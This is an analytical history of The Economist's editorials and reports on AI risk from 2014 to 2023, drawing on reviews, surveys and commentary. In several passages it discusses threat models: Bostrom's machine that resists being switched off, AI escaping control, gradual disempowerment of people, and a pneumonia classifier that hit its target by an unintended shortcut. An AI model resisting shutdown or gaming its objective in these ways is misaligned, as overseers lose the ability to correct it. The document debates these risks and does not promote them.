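# The Economist's editorial stance on AI risk, 2014 to 2026

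## How the newspaper states its opinions, and its early doubts about superintelligence, 2014 to 2016

The Economist is a British weekly on politics, business and economics, with a circulation of about 1.2 million. The Scottish economist James Wilson founded it in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. It still calls itself a newspaper, although most people would call it a magazine. Since 2014 it has written several times about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. It published a cool review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the editorial "How to worry wisely" in 2023, and further editorials in 2026. This account relies on descriptions of the articles by critics, commentators and reference works.

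### One voice, with signed exceptions

Articles in The Economist almost never carry a byline. This convention lets the newspaper speak with one collective voice, and it makes some kinds of article better evidence of the newspaper's views than others. A leader is an unsigned editorial that states the newspaper's opinion. A briefing is a long unsigned article of explanation and analysis, which often runs alongside a leader on the same subject. Special reports and the Technology Quarterly are sets of articles on one subject by a named journalist, so a judgement in one of them is weaker evidence of the newspaper's position than the same judgement in a leader.

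The editor sets editorial policy. John Micklethwait was editor when Bostrom's book came out, and Zanny Minton Beddoes has been editor since February 2015, so the newspaper has published almost all its writing on AI risk under her. A board of trustees formally appoints the editor, and nobody can remove the editor without its permission.

The newspaper is liberal and pro-market, favouring free trade, free movement and deregulation. Its stated mission since Wilson's day has been to oppose "an unworthy, timid ignorance obstructing our progress". This outlook makes it unlikely to campaign against a new technology, but it has made exceptions to its dislike of intervention. It called for a price on carbon emissions in 1987, and in December 2009 it argued in an editorial that the risk of catastrophic climate change outweighed the cost of insuring against it. The case for early work on AI safety has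 much the same form. The newspaper also changes its mind in public. It backed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and by 2007 was calling the war a debacle.

### Bostrom's argument and the review of August 2014

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He argued that it could have almost any final goal, but that nearly every final goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays in existence, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes cleverer and gathers resources. A capable system would therefore probably adopt these as intermediate goals even if nobody programmed them in. One of his examples is a machine whose only purpose is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and which starts turning the whole Earth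 into computing hardware for the calculation. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because that would stop the calculation.

Bostrom added that most goals have unforeseen consequences when written as code, and that superintelligence would most likely follow human-level machine intelligence surprisingly quickly. People would have to solve what he called the control problem for the first superintelligence, with little chance to learn from failure. His argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and a co-author pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom had expressly declined to say that AI was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

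The Economist reviewed Bostrom's book on 9 August 2014 under the headline "Clever cogs". Its reviewer complained that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but still called it valuable. The reviewer argued that bringing a second intelligent species into the world would have implications "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking", even if the prospect seemed remote. The Guardian's reviewer similarly recalled that hopes in the 1960s of machines soon overtaking people had not been met, but advised against dismissing the possibility. The Financial Times's science editor was more persuaded and wanted society to start work on the problem at once.

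So the newspaper accepted from the beginning how high the stakes were. Its reservation was about how far off superintelligence was, which affects how urgently anyone should act but not whether Bostrom was right about intermediate goals.

### The issue of 9 May 2015

By the spring of 2015, several famous people had warned about AI. *Brace yourself, humanity!* (Symons, 2015), a news item on the bioethics site BioEdge, collected some of their warnings. Elon Musk feared that AI might be the biggest existential threat humanity faces, and Bill Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". The physicist Stephen Hawking expected computers to overtake humans within a hundred years and wanted to be sure that the computers' goals matched ours by then. The Economist put AI on its cover on 9 May and answered these fears in a briefing and a leader.

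The briefing, "Rise of the machines", ran under the line "Artificial intelligence scares people—excessively so". Much of it explained deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent advances, which trains large layered networks of simple computing units on data. Its reason for reassurance was that such systems had neither volition nor awareness. There was not yet, in the phrase Symons picked out, "a ghost in the machine".

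One blogger, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, agreed with the newspaper and cited a remark by Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, that there is "a big difference between intelligence and sentience". But the blogger also noted that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, had joined Hawking, Musk and Bostrom in signing an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. The blogger read the letter as forward-looking rather than alarmist, but its signatories show that the argument in 2015 did not divide neatly between worried outsiders and calm experts.

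Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, was harsher. He thought the newspaper's explanation of deep learning was outstanding but its conclusion weak, because the limits of existing computers are no reason to stop worrying about superintelligence. He was surely right about awareness, since a system that plans towards a goal has reason to avoid a shutdown whether or not it feels anything. Volition is harder to dismiss, because Bostrom's argument does depend on a machine that pursues goals, and the face-recognition software of 2015 hardly did that. The briefing described the technology of its day fairly, but it gave little reason for confidence about later systems that people might build specifically to pursue goals.

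In the leader, the newspaper accepted that what Hawking called "full" AI might be distant, but still thought it "prudent for societies to plan for how to cope". It said this would be easier than it seemed, because humans had for some time been creating "autonomous entities with superhuman capacities and unaligned interests", namely government bureaucracies, markets and armies. Chace called this claim outlandish. It certainly fits oddly with the briefing, which offered reassurance on the grounds that machines had no will of their own. The leader instead supposed that machines' interests would diverge from people's, which is the premise that mattered to Bostrom, and replied that societies had coped with such things before.

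### Bureaucracies, markets and armies

This is the most interesting argument in the newspaper's early writing on the subject, and others have since developed it more carefully. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, treats all three as inventions that process information faster, in greater quantities and more accurately than humans can. Each does so by reducing reality to narrow inputs (prices in a market, entries on forms in a bureaucracy, bits in a machine) and then detecting patterns in them. If the three are that similar, long experience with markets and bureaucracies should offer some lessons for machines. The economic historian Brad DeLong takes a similar view in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), which describes the new systems as newer relatives of the old ones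 and the task as getting them to work together.

The Economist, which champions markets, drew comfort from this comparison, but the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used it to criticise capitalism. He argued in BuzzFeed that imagined superintelligences, which pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value, sound a lot like modern capitalism, and concluded that runaway capitalism was the real danger. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disliked Chiang's article, but his reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepted that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers, things that push relentlessly towards a target.

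The newspaper's "easier than it seems" was a generous reading, even of its own examples. People have governed powerful non-human entities, if imperfectly, for centuries. They tax and regulate companies, and they vote governments out. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) makes the same point against those who think superhuman AI is a wholly new problem for the law, but it describes the law's record with corporations and governments as, "to put it diplomatically, mixed". Courts and scholars still argue over what a "reasonable corporation" would do and whether a government can have a guilty mind. Worse, once the law recognised corporations as legal actors, some of them grew strong enough to shape the law to their own ends.

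Another problem with the comparison is that institutions consist of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main reason states and economies serve human interests as well as they do. A state needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service, so it has reason to educate them and, often, to give them rights. It also relies on officials who apply the rules with discretion and soldiers who can refuse to fire. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security police. As a rough test of the claim, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income and depend less on taxing their people. Such states tend to grow more independent of their citizens.

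If they are right, the newspaper could take comfort from armies and bureaucracies because these are staffed by people, who can resign or leak documents. An AI system need not have such people inside it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could also replace the officials, soldiers and workers who hold existing institutions in check, leaving those institutions less governable than they were in 2015. They describe a slow loss of human influence rather than the resistant machine of Bostrom's book. They acknowledge that states staffed entirely by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that dependence on people set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

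Companies also differ from a superintelligent AI in speed and ability. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks faster than people, one that combines many minds, and one that thinks better. According to *Are corporations superintelligent*, a reference article on AI safety, companies come closest to the second. They can engineer a whole phone or run thousands of coffee shops at once because such work divides into pieces small enough for one person, but adding staff does not make them think faster. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a corporation performs somewhere between below-human and high-human level on tasks that do not split up well. Regulators, courts and journalists can keep up with such an opponent at least some of the time. Kolt worries about AI agents, potentially billions of them, making rapid small decisions that are harmless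 individually but destructive together, under laws not written for such speed and scale.

The leader's comparison works fairly well for AI used inside firms and ministries, where people can still overrule it. Nearly all the AI in use in 2015 was of this kind, and the advice to plan was sound whatever one's view of the risk. But the comparison works badly for the case Hawking and Bostrom had raised, a system that resists correction and outpaces the people trying to correct it.

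### Jobs, and the special report of June 2016

The Economist also worried about employment. In March 2014, shortly before Bostrom's book appeared, it published a special report on robotics that included an article headlined "Job destruction by robots could outweigh creation". Salon (2014) said the article also blamed globalisation and the arrival of women in the workforce, and hedged so heavily that its thesis was hard to see. Salon still found it notable, because a newspaper so committed to free markets rarely questions innovation.

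Two years later the newspaper focused mainly on jobs. On 25 June 2016 it published a special report on AI by Tom Standage, one of its journalists. In an introductory line, the newspaper asked whether AI would "cause mass unemployment or even destroy mankind" and said that history could provide some clues. *Artificial intelligence. The return of the machinery question* (Aguilar, 2016), a summary for an economics institute at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, shows that the opening article included both fears, that AI might have goals incompatible with those of humanity and that it might put millions out of work. Standage could support the second with a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

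The economist David Ricardo wrote about the "machinery question" in 1821, when he took up the opinion among labourers that machines often harmed their interests. Wladawsky-Berger (2016), a technologist who blogged about the report, quotes its main historical example. In 19th-century America the amount of coarse cloth that one weaver could produce in an hour rose by a factor of 50. Cloth became cheaper, demand grew, and the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. The newspaper acknowledged that decades passed before wages fully reflected the gains, and that governments took a century to respond with new education and welfare systems. It expected the next transition to be faster.

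The accompanying leader, "March of the machines", set out the policy conclusions. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence. March of the machines* (Garcìa Veiga, 2016), the newspaper held that technology had ultimately created more jobs than it destroyed, and asked how employers and governments could help existing workers learn new skills and prepare later generations for workplaces full of AI. It wanted welfare systems to let firms hire and fire easily while supporting the unemployed as they retrained. Wladawsky-Berger names Denmark's "flexicurity" as the model. The programme is pro-market, but it gives the state a fair amount to do.

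The special report devoted one article, "Frankenstein's paperclips", to machines escaping control. The title alludes to Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them. The subheading read "Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control". The article presented Bostrom as the best-known voice on the dangers of advanced AI, then reported the views of researchers who thought the fear was exaggerated and based more on science fiction than on science (Aguilar, 2016). Ng, by then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there.

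Ng's comparison makes the same point as the 2014 review, that superintelligence is far off, but more dismissively. It holds only if there is time to act after the landing, which Bostrom denied. The subheading described what technologists believed and appeared in a signed report, so it commits the newspaper to less than a leader would.

The article did leave open whether AI should be spread widely. Some researchers favoured this because they thought the danger lay in highly centralised machines, and that a single system going wrong would do less damage if the technology were widespread. Musk had helped to found OpenAI in December 2015 partly for this reason, with more than $1bn in funding and a promise to publish its results. Others objected that proliferation would make AI harder to regulate. The article also covered more immediate risks. FindFace, an app that matched a photograph of a stranger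 to a social-media profile, could help the police find witnesses, but it could also help an authoritarian government identify people who had attended a protest years before. Researchers disagreed about military uses of AI. Bengio wanted a complete ban, while the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might behave more ethically than soldiers, since they would not loot, rape or lose their judgement under stress.

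## The 2020 report on the limits of AI

Four years after Standage's report, The Economist published another long report on AI, this time complaining that the technology did too little. The report, the Technology Quarterly of 13 June 2020, consisted of seven articles by its journalist Tim Cross. In the first, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* (Cross, 2020), he argued that AI had made real progress but had not lived up to the grander claims people made for it.

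Some of those claims were grand. *A reality check on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a blog post that quotes the report at length, gives the two main forecasts. PwC, a consultancy, predicted that AI would add $16trn to the world economy by 2030, and its rival McKinsey put the figure at $13trn, about as much as China's economy produced in 2018. Google's boss, Sundar Pichai, called AI "more profound than fire or electricity".

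Cross contrasted this with the pandemic then under way. *Artificial intelligence and its limits* (cristobalrn, 2020), a summary of his articles for the Mexican economics institute that had covered the 2016 report, relates that AI had done little in an emergency that should have suited it. Health workers were tracing contacts by telephone, doctors were testing existing drugs, and painted pavement markings and plastic screens were keeping people apart.

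Cross divided the difficulties into practical ones, which slow the spread of AI, and deeper ones in the algorithms, which limit what AI can do. A shortage of data or money may delay superintelligence, but only a limit in the algorithms gives much reason to think it will not come.

### Data and computing power

In machine learning, the method behind modern AI, a computer works out its own rules from large numbers of examples. Good examples can be hard to find. *For AI, data are harder to come by than you think* (Portilla, 2020) describes Amazon's shops without tills, where cameras follow what each customer takes from the shelves. No public archive of people shopping existed, so Amazon used its own employees as test shoppers and added virtual ones made with graphics software. Cognilytica, a consultancy, estimated that preparing data took 80% of the time on a typical AI project. MBH, a Chinese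 company, employed more than 300,000 people to label pictures of faces, street scenes and X-rays.

Data can also be misleading. In 2019 America's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 face-recognition algorithms, and many were markedly less accurate for black people's faces than for white people's. The training data may have been the cause, since IBM found that over 80% of the faces in three widely used collections had light skin. Amazon abandoned a recruitment program in 2017 because it favoured men. The program had learned from the CVs of people the company had already hired, who were mostly men. Deleting an applicant's sex from the data does not necessarily remove the bias, as an algorithm may be able to infer sex from hobbies or previous jobs.

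The shortage of labelled data turned out to matter much less for language. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and the text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a model trained on about half a trillion words, two weeks before Cross's report appeared. His point about bias has held up better, because a model that learns from what people have written can learn their prejudices too.

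Computing power was the other practical worry. *Computing hardware. The cost of training machines is becoming a problem* (cristobalrn, 2020) cited OpenAI's calculation that the computing needed to train the most advanced models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling about every three and a half months. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst put the cost of training one language system at roughly $3m, a sum affordable for Facebook but not for start-ups. Meanwhile, Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, was coming to an end.

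Cross looked at several ways round this. Graphcore, a chipmaker, said its specialised chips were 10 to 50 times as efficient as graphics processors. Some researchers hoped to imitate the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, compared with about 15 kilowatts for a chip from another firm, Cerebras. But quantum computers and brain-like chips were a long way off, so researchers would have to make do with existing technology for the near future.

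AI firms kept paying for computing power, and bought much more of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100m to train. Cross was right that costs would rise, but although they kept out small firms, they did not stop progress. His own report cited a good argument for the spending, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. "The Bitter Lesson" argued that attempts to build human understanding into computers rarely work, and that most progress had come from applying more computing power. If Sutton was right, the lack of built-in understanding mattered little as long as somebody would pay for bigger machines.

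### Patterns without understanding

More fundamentally, Cross objected that machine-learning systems were "powerful pattern-recognition tools" that struggled with reasoning, common sense and applying what they had learned to new situations. He called such a system an "artificial idiot savant".

Cross's main example was driving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explained that a system which links inputs to outputs statistically cannot cope with events that are rare in its training data, and that many such events happen on roads, such as a horse escaping or a man running out in a chicken suit. One study found that a few stickers could make a car mistake a stop sign for a 45mph speed limit sign. In another, a computer classified a motorbike seen from an odd angle as a parachute. Cross concluded that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all". This was too gloomy, since Waymo opened a driverless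 taxi service to the public in Phoenix four months later, though it expanded slowly.

He was much more wrong about language. He wrote that chatbots produced "a shallow appearance of understanding, without the reality", and that this would limit how useful they could become. Christopher Manning of Stanford University gave him a reason: a language model has only text or speech to learn from, whereas a baby also has tones of voice, its parents' gaze and a physical world to explore. The blog post *A reality check on Artificial Intelligence* made much the same argument about GPT-3 in August 2020, quoting a critic who thought the model "lacks the ability to reason abstractly".

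That was a defensible view of GPT-3, but it did not hold for the larger models that followed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists later advances, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest, AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That hypothesis includes the problem Bostrom had given his imaginary machine. Cross's practical prediction, that a lack of understanding would keep such systems from being very useful, was wrong, although philosophers can still argue about whether they understand anything.

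Some of the oddities he described remain. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants, each group built around a question that at least one leading model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five passed only 85.8% of the groups on average when they had to answer every variant correctly on each of four runs, and weaker models did far worse. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

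Because the researchers chose questions that a model had already got wrong, their figures probably overstate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The results also differ from what Cross described, because the top five models could solve every group of questions when allowed four attempts, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. For a firm that wants to automate its accounts, inconsistency may be nearly as bad as inability. It is much less reassuring than inability when the ability is dangerous, since a model that succeeds on most attempts can still do harm.

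### Reluctant firms and the next winter

Firms were also disappointed with AI in 2020. Boston Consulting Group and MIT polled almost 2,500 bosses, and seven in ten said their AI projects had had little impact so far. Despite its $16trn forecast for AI, PwC found that the share of bosses planning to deploy it across their firms had dropped from 20% to 4% in a year. In *Businesses are finding AI hard to adopt* (cristobalrn, 2020), Cross's explanation is that large companies change slowly, and that managers who admired what Google and Facebook had done with AI underestimated how hard it would be in their own industries. Even the internet companies still needed human moderators. When they sent them home during the pandemic, they warned that their automated systems might make more mistakes.

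In medicine, too, there was a gap between a good result and a working service. The blog Healthcare Economist highlights Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should obviously stop training radiologists. By 2020 radiologists were in short supply. A system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could make the correct referral from a retinal scan 94% of the time, matching human experts. Pearse Keane, a doctor whom Cross interviewed, cautioned that it would take time to turn such a demonstration into something hospitals could use.

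This was probably the soundest part of the report, but it was about how quickly organisations adopt AI, with little on how capable AI might become. Cross also thought AI was unlikely to add the equivalent of China's economy to world output by 2030, a forecast that can't be checked until the decade is over.

In his last article, Cross asked whether another "AI winter" was coming, a collapse in funding and interest like the two the field had already been through. Portilla (2020) retells the history in *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations*. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an ancestor of today's learning algorithms. The American navy paid for it, hoping for a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of itself. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron could not do certain elementary tasks, and research on neural networks dwindled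 for a decade. A second boom ended in the 1980s.

Cross did not expect a third AI winter, because AI was already too useful and too widely used. Wladawsky-Berger reports that Cross thought an "AI autumn" more likely, similar to the slump in information technology after the dotcom crash, which ended after a few years.

Cross expected people to slow the adoption of AI further. He thought that as they got to know its mixture of power and fragility, they might be reluctant to trust it with important decisions. In February 2020 a Dutch court had ruled against SyRI, a system that combined data from several government departments to detect tax and benefit fraud, because the government had not properly balanced catching fraud against protecting privacy. About half of Americans told pollsters they would refuse to install a contact-tracing app that tracked their location. Even in China, where the government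 was using face recognition to help run a police state in Xinjiang, 74% of respondents to one survey were unhappy with the technology's growing use.

He was right that there would be no AI winter, but the autumn he predicted did not come either. Political resistance did grow, but from 2023 many of the people calling for restraint feared that large language models were becoming too capable, which was not the objection he had in mind.

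### What the limits implied about risk

Cross's report, a signed piece rather than a leader, dealt with human extinction in part of one sentence. He wrote that worries about computers making radiologists or lorry drivers obsolete seemed overblown, "let alone, as some doom-mongers suggest, posing a threat to humanity's survival". In his closing article, he acknowledged that AI safety was a small but growing field.

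Cross wrote that the drawbacks he described set fundamental limits on AI "without another breakthrough". This gives some support to a reader who concludes that superintelligence was not a pressing matter, since there would be plenty of time if machine learning were near its limits and nothing better were in sight. But how reassuring this is depends on how likely a breakthrough was.

Whether a breakthrough followed is debatable. The language models of the next few years still learned statistical patterns from data, as the systems of 2020 did, but on a far larger scale and with better training. If that counts as a breakthrough, Cross's sentence was correct but offered little reassurance, because GPT-3 was already out. Otherwise, the limits were not fundamental. I would not criticise him too harshly for this, since plenty of researchers shared his doubts, but the argument was a weak basis for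 dismissing a danger to everyone alive.

Cross also gave a different reason for reassurance from the newspaper's briefing of May 2015, which had cited machines' lack of volition and awareness. Cross cited their lack of competence. Competence is easier to measure than volition or awareness, and companies were spending heavily to increase it.

One of Cross's examples supports the opposite view. In 2018 researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital network in New York, found that a system for spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays did markedly worse on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, partly from a small metal token in the corner of the image, and one hospital in the training data had far more pneumonia than the others. The researchers called this "cheating". Cross used the case to show, correctly, that machines match inputs to outputs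 without grasping the context. But the system had also met its designers' target in a way they did not intend, which is a small, harmless version of the problem Bostrom described. Making a system more capable does not solve this problem, because a more capable system can find shortcuts that its designers would never think to look for.

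## "How to worry wisely": the response to ChatGPT and the call for a pause, 2022 to 2023

Cross's doubts about AI's competence were soon out of date. On 11 June 2022 The Economist published a briefing on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. According to *The world that Bert built* (cristobalrn, 2023), Graphcore, one of the chipmakers in Cross's report, was now trying to build a supercomputer ten times as powerful as the best existing one. It called the machine the Good Computer, after Jack Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good had written that a machine that surpassed human intelligence could design still cleverer machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion".

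The new models had abilities that nobody had planned. In *Foundation Models*, Wladawsky-Berger describes how OpenAI put GPT-3 online in 2020 and soon found that it could write software, although the company had trained it with English in mind. It could do this because many of the web pages in its training data showed computer code next to a description of what the code did. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a plain description in the user's prompt, which its makers had not foreseen either. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2.

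If developers cannot tell what a larger model can do until they have trained it, the limits of this year's model are a poor guide to the limits of next year's. The newspaper's writers had found such limits reassuring since 2015.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About a million people used it within a week and 100 million within two months, often for schoolwork or wedding speeches. Microsoft put the technology into its search engine, Bing, whose chatbot suggested to a journalist that he leave his wife. Opinion on AI risk shifted within months. When the editors of Asterisk magazine began commissioning an issue on the subject in January 2023, they expected mainly to have to persuade outsiders to take it seriously. By June, Asterisk's *Why Worry?* could cite public warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called AI an "existential risk".

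### The call for a pause

The best-known demand of that spring came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. Its open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

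The request was narrower than some critics assumed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it did not cover other AI research or products already on the market. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune, counted more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The total eventually passed 31,000.

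The letter's position on the burden of proof was more radical than the six-month pause for which it is best remembered. It held that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and that the greater a system's potential effects, the more confidence they needed. Nobody could have met that standard for GPT-4, and it is hard to think of a general-purpose technology whose inventors could have met it at the start.

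### The leader of 20 April 2023

The Economist made "How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence" the theme of its 22 April issue and published the leader online two days earlier. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the leader's opening question, "How worried should you be?", and its acknowledgement that large language models had "surprised even their creators". The fullest independent account of the argument is *Technology and society. How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (Carmona, 2023), another summary from the Mexican economics institute. According to this summary, the newspaper discusses jobs, then extinction, then regulation.

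The newspaper's view on jobs had not changed since 2016. It argued that a model's ability to summarise documents or write code did not prove that people would become dispensable. This is reasonable as long as there are tasks that machines cannot do, but history is little guide to the effects of a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey the newspaper cited, the aggregate forecast of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that such machines would exist by 2059.

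The newspaper reported that experts were divided on the risk of extinction. It objected that many of the gloomier predictions were extremely speculative, since they assumed, for instance, that a future AI could easily get hold of energy, money and computer systems. This objection was better than those of 2015 and 2020 because it identified missing steps in the argument that a clever machine could lead to catastrophe.

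A fairly good answer to it, though, is that people may supply the missing steps themselves. As Carmona notes, large technology firms were already building language models into their main office products. In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and other researchers argued in *Managing AI risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) that AI systems might not need to plot to gain influence, since companies, governments and armies could feel forced to hand it over as the systems became faster and cheaper than human workers. In one small example, a Pakistani court had already consulted GPT-4 on a bail decision that April.

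A long essay in the same issue was more dismissive than the leader. Wladawsky-Berger identifies its main author as Ludwig Siegele, the newspaper's European business editor. Siegele found it "hard to imagine" language models acquiring the power to "replace us", a phrase that also appears in the pause letter. He thought "a technology need not be world-ending to be world-changing", and compared the models with the web browser, the printing press and Freud's theory of the unconscious. He did worry about propaganda, and expected people to use the models to set up networks of fake websites and social-media accounts on demand.

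### What the researchers had told the survey

The newspaper cited a 2022 survey to show how divided the experts were. Of the researchers who answered, 48% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, while 25% put the chance at zero. The median estimate was 5%. People debating AI have long cited these figures, often without including the survey question.

These figures come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied (17%). It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely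 bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, but the average was 14% because a minority gave it far more. The median for the best outcome was 10%.

The 5% is a probability that assumes the machines get built, and it covers any extremely bad outcome, with extinction as the example. Carmona turns it into the chance of extinction in his summary of the leader, and into the share of researchers who are convinced of disaster in his summary of another article in the issue. AI Impacts did ask some respondents directly for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was again 5%. It asked others a narrower version, which specified that people had lost control of the AI, and their median was 10%, though the narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted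 themselves, but the gap gives an idea of how rough the numbers are.

Critics have attacked the survey on several grounds, including the number of responses. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* pointed out that only 149 people answered the direct question and 162 the narrower one. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it gives each respondent a random selection of questions so that it can ask more overall, and that hardly anyone skips one. But the leader's figures came from the question about the five outcomes, which more people answered.

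The low response rate is a more serious worry, since researchers who fear AI may be more likely to respond. But the invitations did not mention risk, and in the 2023 follow-up survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. A committed minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

The wording of the questions is harder to defend. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that he doubted most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how humanity would die out.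 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, regards the answers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. But people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey showed that this was false.

The Economist had come close to making that assumption itself. In 2016, the year the newspaper ran its subheading about unworried "techies", the median in AI Impacts' first survey was also 5%. Most researchers thought disaster unlikely, but far fewer ruled it out.

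The April 2023 issue also contained a lower estimate. *Generative AI. How generative models could go wrong* (Carmona, 2023), a science article, reported early results from a forecasting study. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 3.9% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Specialists may well exaggerate the dangers of their own field, but superforecasters earned their records on questions settled within a year or so, and no one has a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

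Even the lower figure is about one chance in 260. The newspaper's own argument for insuring against climate change would justify spending something to reduce a risk of that size, though the survey cannot show how much.

### Modest rules, with room to tighten them

The Economist thought governments should regulate AI without panicking, to deal with tangible problems such as intellectual property rather than to save humanity. It had earlier taken comfort from society's experience with bureaucracies, markets and armies, but now it discussed in some detail how to govern machines.

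*The Economist* compared what several governments were doing. China was the strictest, requiring companies to register AI products for official assessment before release. The European Union proposed obligations that rose with the risk of each use, from music at the low end to subliminal advertising and remote biometric identification at the high end, backed by monitoring and fines. Britain and America preferred to rely on existing rules and encourage investment. The British government had just published a white paper along these lines, and companies liked it, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023). America's main federal documents on AI were advisory, as CSET's *Worth Knowing* pointed out, though President Joe Biden had begun to hint at going further.

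The ranking did not hold for long. China loosened its draft rules before they took effect that summer, and Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* later described the Chinese approach as light-touch, business-friendly and meant mainly as a signal to speed up technological progress.

The newspaper itself concluded that language models, like a new industry, needed new legislation. It wanted modest rules at first, which governments could tighten as they learned more. It thought governments might need something like the agreements that govern nuclear weapons if evidence of existential risk emerged. It also wanted new public bodies to study the safety and ethics of AI. This was a substantial programme for a newspaper that generally favours deregulation, and it went further than the British or American government then proposed.

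The newspaper also disagreed with the pause letter about the burden of proof. The letter required evidence of safety before anyone built a more powerful system, whereas the newspaper would let companies carry on and required evidence of danger before governments took drastic measures.

### Can the evidence come in time?

The obvious objection is that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful. The newspaper's own science article included a version of it from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He warned in 1960 that machines could develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen and did not want, and that people had to understand their machines before it was too late to change course. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues argued that people would find it hard to intervene if AI systems became skilled enough at gaining influence over banks, supply chains and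 armies. In The Geneva Observer's *AI in the Common Interest*, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and the economist Mariana Mazzucato wrote that governments had rescued economies at great cost after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, but that nobody knew whether intervening afterwards would be enough with AI. They cited The Economist on how often developers were surprised by their own creations.

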